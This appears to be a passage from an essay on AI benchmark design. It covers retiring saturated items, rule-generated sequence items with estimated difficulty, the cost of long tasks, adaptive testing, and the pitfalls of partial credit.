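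In the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the strict measure with reasoning off and 44.7% at its high reasoning setting. Home users often turn reasoning off, so a test meant for them should include runs without it.

### Replacing old items and paying for long tasks

An item that frontier systems always solve can still separate small models from each other, so designers shouldn't drop it until every tier solves it. After that, they can use it to check reliability by requiring many successes in a row. But reliability checks can't replace harder items for long. The best models get 98% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single attempt, only months after researchers wrote them, and the leader's strict score is above 90%.

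A designer can look for new items among the tasks that current models fail, though this carries the risk of faulty keys described above, or generate items whose difficulty is roughly known in advance. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) builds sequences from explicit rules and estimates the difficulty of each from the length of the shortest description found for it, using the small open model Qwen3-14B as the reference. One rule takes the name of each month, reverses it, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number, so the sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3. A program can produce endless new items this way, so leaks are less of a concern. The estimates are upper bounds, because someone may later find a shorter description. Sequence puzzles are also very different from most real work, and a designer would still need to test the items on real models, because other predictions of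 difficulty have done badly.

Long tasks better match the work people want to delegate, but they are expensive to run. If one attempt at a day-long programming task costs $10, six attempts at each of 100 tasks by 30 models would cost $180,000, or $6,000 per model, before paying anyone to write the tasks or check the results. By comparison, Arena-Hard's 500 prompts cost $25 per model.

Evaluators can save money by choosing the tasks that provide the most information per dollar. Task length alone is a poor guide to which tasks those are, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. An adaptive test could start with cheap, short tasks to get a rough estimate of a model's ability, then use only the long tasks close to that level. Partial credit for each completed stage provides more information per attempt, but it can hide a failure at the most important stage, as it did for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

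Short tasks can't entirely replace long ones for measuring how far open models lag on long work. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on a long simulated attack than on narrow tasks.
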